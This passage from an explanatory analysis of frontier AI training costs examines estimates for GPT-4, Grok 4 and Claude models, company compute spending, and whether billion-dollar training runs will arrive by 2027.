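The total of $141 million may also be wrong. It covers the last quarter of 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere gives MiniMax's research computing as $142 million for the three 2025 quarters alone. If the company spent at the same rate in the last quarter of 2024, the total was about $190 million, and final runs made up about 17% of it.

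Z.ai's figure covers only what the company paid outside providers, so any research on its own hardware would make the true share lower than 12.3%.

The main result holds despite these problems. Even if Z.ai's final runs cost twice the estimate, three-quarters of its research computing would still have gone to something else. GPT-4 fits the pattern too, since the Index's $78 million is 19% of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing and data in 2022, and the leaked $63 million is 15%. Some of that budget was not for research, but probably not much, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November that year.

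Later budgets are harder to use in this way, because developers now spend far more on serving customers. Anthropic is the clearest case. It filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives that figure for the first half of the year. In the third quarter, the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing, about 23 times as much as in all of 2023. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) attributes the quarter's loss to computing bought on short contracts. Computing took almost 60% of the quarter's revenue, which Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts at $17 billion.

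Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, so research took about 60% of the total. The research share was 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai, which had much smaller businesses. Epoch calls the Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. They come from The Information's reporting on the company's projections, and Epoch derived the $2.7 billion from a reported profit margin, treating the whole cost of providing the service as computing.

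The $10 billion is therefore only an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on research computing that quarter, and final runs would be a fraction of that. The 2025 split may no longer hold after a year of such growth. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers. If it does, estimates of its costs based on amortized hardware will become more accurate, and those based on rental prices less so.

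### How far the headline figures fall short

The $78 million and $191 million figures understate what it costs to make a model, as critics often point out, and company accounts suggest that the shortfall is larger than Cottier and colleagues assumed. If the three companies' ratios held for GPT-4, the Index's figure would rise to between about $350 million and $810 million.

The upper part of that range is very unlikely. According to the leaked budget, OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on all its computing and data in 2022, and GPT-4 finished training in August of that year. To reach $810 million, OpenAI would have needed to spend hundreds of millions on GPT-4 in earlier years, when it was a smaller company. So $400 million is a rough ceiling for GPT-4's computing at the prices OpenAI paid. The $170 million in the table above is more likely, though the newer accounts suggest it is too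 low.

Some of what OpenAI learned from its other research was useful for later models, so how much of that research to charge to GPT-4 is partly a matter of choice. A company has to recover the cost of its failures from the models it sells, so leaving them out understates what the business costs. But an investor asking what one more model would cost shouldn't count research the company has already paid for.

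The final run may be closer to the full cost for a company that follows a few months behind the leaders. Much of the research spending goes on finding out which ideas work, and a follower can learn some of that from publications, rumors or the leading models' output. Denain and Wu expected such companies to devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was about the same. Denain and Wu drew no conclusion because they had data on only three companies and the errors were large.

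## The forecast of billion-dollar training runs and what later runs cost

Cottier and colleagues also used their estimates to project future training costs. They plotted the logarithm of amortized cost against release date for 41 frontier models from October 2015 to the end of 2023. A straight line on such a plot means that costs multiply by the same factor every year. The best-fitting line rose by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 2.4, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, costs double about every nine months.

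Training costs estimated from rental prices, for 36 models, grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with an interval of 2.1 to 3.1. The rental-price and amortized-cost methods can agree on growth and still differ by a factor of two on GPT-4, because an error that scales every model's cost equally doesn't change the growth rate. An error in the price of TPUs, Google's chips, affects only some of the models, so it can change the growth rate. When the researchers left out models trained on TPUs, amortized costs grew by a factor of 3.0 a year.

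Individual models often lie far from the line. Release date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of amortized cost.

### The projection to 2027

Cottier and colleagues started their forecast from GPT-4, which had the highest amortized cost in their data, rather than extending the fitted line. They assumed that costs would grow by a factor of 2.4 per year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, and concluded that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

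The forecast is for the amortized cost of a single final training run, in 2023 dollars. It doesn't cover models that developers keep secret, and it depends on the trend continuing. The choice of measure matters because the acquisition cost of GPT-4's hardware was already $800 million.

The date at which costs reach $1 billion follows from the starting cost and the growth rate:

years to $1 billion = log($1 billion / starting cost) / log(yearly growth factor)

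| Starting point | Yearly growth | Reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, $40 million amortized | 2.4 | November 2026 |
| GPT-4, $40 million amortized | 2.0 | November 2027 |
| GPT-4, $40 million amortized | 2.9 | March 2026 |
| GPT-4, $12 million (low end of its range) | 2.4 | April 2028 |
| GPT-4, $160 million (high end of its range) | 2.4 | April 2025 |
| GPT-4, $78 million at rental prices | 2.5 | December 2025 |
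| Gemini Ultra, $30 million amortized | 2.4 | December 2027 |
| Gemini Ultra, $191 million at rental prices | 2.5 | September 2025 |

The projected date of the first billion-dollar training run varies by 20 months across the interval for the growth rate, and by three years given the uncertainty about GPT-4's cost. Cottier and colleagues thought training costs might reach $1 billion sooner than they projected, because rental prices and press reports suggested higher costs.

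The first billion-dollar training run may also come later than forecast, because a projection that starts from a model well above the trend tends to be too high. GPT-4's amortized cost was ten times that of Megatron-Turing NLG, released 17 months earlier, while the trend implies an increase of about 3.5 times over that period.

### Earlier and bolder forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected billion-dollar runs much sooner. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reported that Amodei had suggested in August 2023 that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that a $10 billion model might follow by 2025. In a New York Times interview in April 2024, he again said he expected a single run that year to cost close to $1 billion. Cottier and colleagues paraphrased the rest of his forecast as "up to ten billion-dollar training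 runs in the next two years", which could mean ten runs at $1 billion each or single runs at $10 billion. His earlier statement makes the second reading more likely. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025*, he said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way.

On the trend in amortized cost, the most expensive run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $190 million, a fifth of what Amodei expected. Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortized cost, but he may have been including experiments too. Spending estimates for that period don't support his numbers for final runs. OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on all its final runs in 2024, and Anthropic spent an estimated $4.1 billion on all its research computing in 2025, too little to include a $10 billion run. Amodei knew Anthropic's plans, but he was also raising money for them.

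Before the paper came out, Epoch AI had made a steeper projection. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that training costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute grew fourfold while hardware efficiency improved by a factor of 1.3. The median projection reached $140 billion by 2030. Sevilla called it "a naive extrapolation based on historical data". Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million gives about $15 billion at the start of 2030. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Meyer describes the larger one simply as a hardware cost, but a small difference in the growth rate also has a large effect over seven years.

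Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing policy, warned in 2023 that by around the mid-2030s the hardware for one model could in theory cost more than US GDP for a year. He argued that the trend therefore has to break at some stage.

### The most expensive runs with published estimates

The 2025 edition of the AI Index added two large models from 2024. At rental prices, it estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost $170 million to train and Grok-2, from Elon Musk's xAI, cost $107 million. Both estimates were below the new edition's figure for Gemini Ultra, $192 million. If costs had followed the rental-price trend from GPT-4, the most expensive model would have cost about $270 million by July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out.

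The $170 million estimate also seems to rest on a high hourly price. Stanford HAI reports that the run drew 25.3 million watts and lasted about 90 days. If each H100 accounted for about 1.6 kilowatts, including the rest of the server, networking and cooling, Meta used about 16,000 chips for a total of 34 million chip-hours. The estimate then works out to about $5 per chip-hour. At $2, a typical price a year later, the same run would have cost about $70 million.

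The largest published estimate is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, about seven times as many as Llama 3.1, and cost $490 million. Epoch AI based its estimate of chip-hours on what was known about the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, so the total is quite uncertain.

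Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways and got $490 million both times. The first multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. The second was an amortized cost, including 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity at 8 to 20 cents each. Because both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, their agreement supports the price per chip-hour but not that number.

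Extrapolated from GPT-4 to July 2025, the amortized cost trend reaches about $310 million and the rental-price trend about $660 million. Grok 4 cost 60% more than the amortized figure and 25% less than the rental-price figure.

However, Epoch AI's second calculation for Grok 4 is not quite comparable with the amortized trend, because it appears to leave out the depreciation before the run that the 2024 method includes. Stanford HAI's figures for the H100's speed and speed per dollar imply a price of about $45,000. This seems to include a share of the server, because the same calculation gives $24,000 for an A100, close to its price with a server. Adding the network brings the H100 to about $55,000. If xAI began the run two years after the chip became available, the 2024 formulas give about $260 million for hardware. Electricity brings the total to roughly $300 million, almost exactly on the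 trend.

Costs have since fallen behind the forecast trend. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts the highest amortized cost in Epoch's database at each date, in 2023 dollars. As of July 2026 the record was about ten times GPT-4's cost, or some $400 million, while the trend had reached about $720 million. A tenfold increase since March 2023 is growth of 2.0 times a year, the bottom of the interval that Cottier and colleagues gave. At that rate, the record would reach $1 billion in November 2027. Poleg doesn't name the record model, but it is probably Grok 4, whose estimated cost of $490 million is 12 times GPT-4's before adjusting for inflation. If so, no model released in the year after Grok 4 had a higher published estimate.

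### The loss of information

Epoch can only estimate costs for models about which it has enough information, so a run more expensive than the record in its database could already have taken place. Stanford HAI described Llama 3.1 as one of the few 2024 models whose cost Epoch could estimate, and noted that companies were disclosing less as competition grew.

The following edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), dropped the series. Its research and development chapter covers computing capacity, energy use and carbon emissions but has no section on training costs. The chapter reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code.

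The loss of training duration is the most serious for cost estimates, because outsiders need both the duration and the number of chips to calculate chip-hours. The 2026 edition notes that outsiders can still estimate training compute, which has continued to rise. But without hardware details they have to infer it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it. The edition also states that its recent comparisons of American and Chinese models are not fully substantiated, because American developers have not reported their compute.

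### Cheaper runs

Some developers have trained strong models for far less than the trend implies. The best-known example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek put its training cost at $5.6 million, based on renting chips for the final run at $2 per chip-hour. Stanford HAI notes that critics put the true development cost, including salaries, hardware purchases and research, much higher.

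DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million should be compared with the AI Index's $78 million for GPT-4, which leaves out the same costs and is 14 times as much. DeepSeek-V3 shows that training a good model no longer required a budget as large as GPT-4's. It isn't evidence against the forecast, which is about the most expensive run.

Anthropic's recent disclosure is more relevant because it comes from a company at the frontier. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers both pretraining, which teaches a model to predict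 text, and reinforcement learning, which then rewards it for good answers and completed tasks.

The limit of 10^26 FLOP is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4. What it means in dollars depends on utilization, which tends to be lower in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate long answers piece by piece. On H100s at $2 an hour, the ceiling is:

| Utilization | H100-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost |
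|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $160 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $225 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $375 million |

Such a model would cost $1 billion at this price only if utilization were below 6%. The true costs are probably lower than those in the table, since newer chips do more work per dollar. An H100 also performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here, so if Anthropic was counting 8-bit operations, the costs would be about half as high.

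Anthropic had some reason to publish a low number, because it makes the company's researchers look efficient. But publishing it also gave competitors information that developers usually keep secret. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish said that Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors, so the low figures may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

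If outsiders overestimated Claude's compute, they probably overestimated its cost by a similar proportion. Estimates based on benchmark scores are especially prone to this error, because a developer with better algorithms needs less compute to reach the same score.

### Whether the next runs will reach a billion dollars

Kaplan's statement covered only most Claude models. The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov argued that the largest ones, such as Claude Fable 5, could well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. He guessed 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5, which would cost about $480 million on H100s at 35% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, nearly the same as Grok 4. For Anthropic's next large model he guessed 1.5 × 10^27, which would cost $2.4 billion on H100s, or $1.2 billion on chips that do twice as much computation per dollar. He had just revised several of these guesses downward because of Anthropic's disclosure.

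Developers could afford a billion-dollar training run. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 an hour, $1 billion buys 500 million H100-hours, or 208,000 chips for 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is faster than training costs were growing in the 2024 trend.

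AI companies may have less reason to spend a billion dollars on one training run, since reinforcement learning can improve a model without a larger pretraining run. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes Kaplan's example of Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The three successive models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

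Cottier and colleagues left out fine-tuned versions of other models in their data to avoid counting the same training twice. But when a developer keeps training one model and releases several versions along the way, it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins, which also makes the forecast harder to judge. A company could spend $1 billion on a line of models without any single release costing that much.

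Anthropic's next large model will come too late for the forecast. Amodei wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed its pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Even without the delay, a typical three-month run starting in November would not have finished by the start of 2027.
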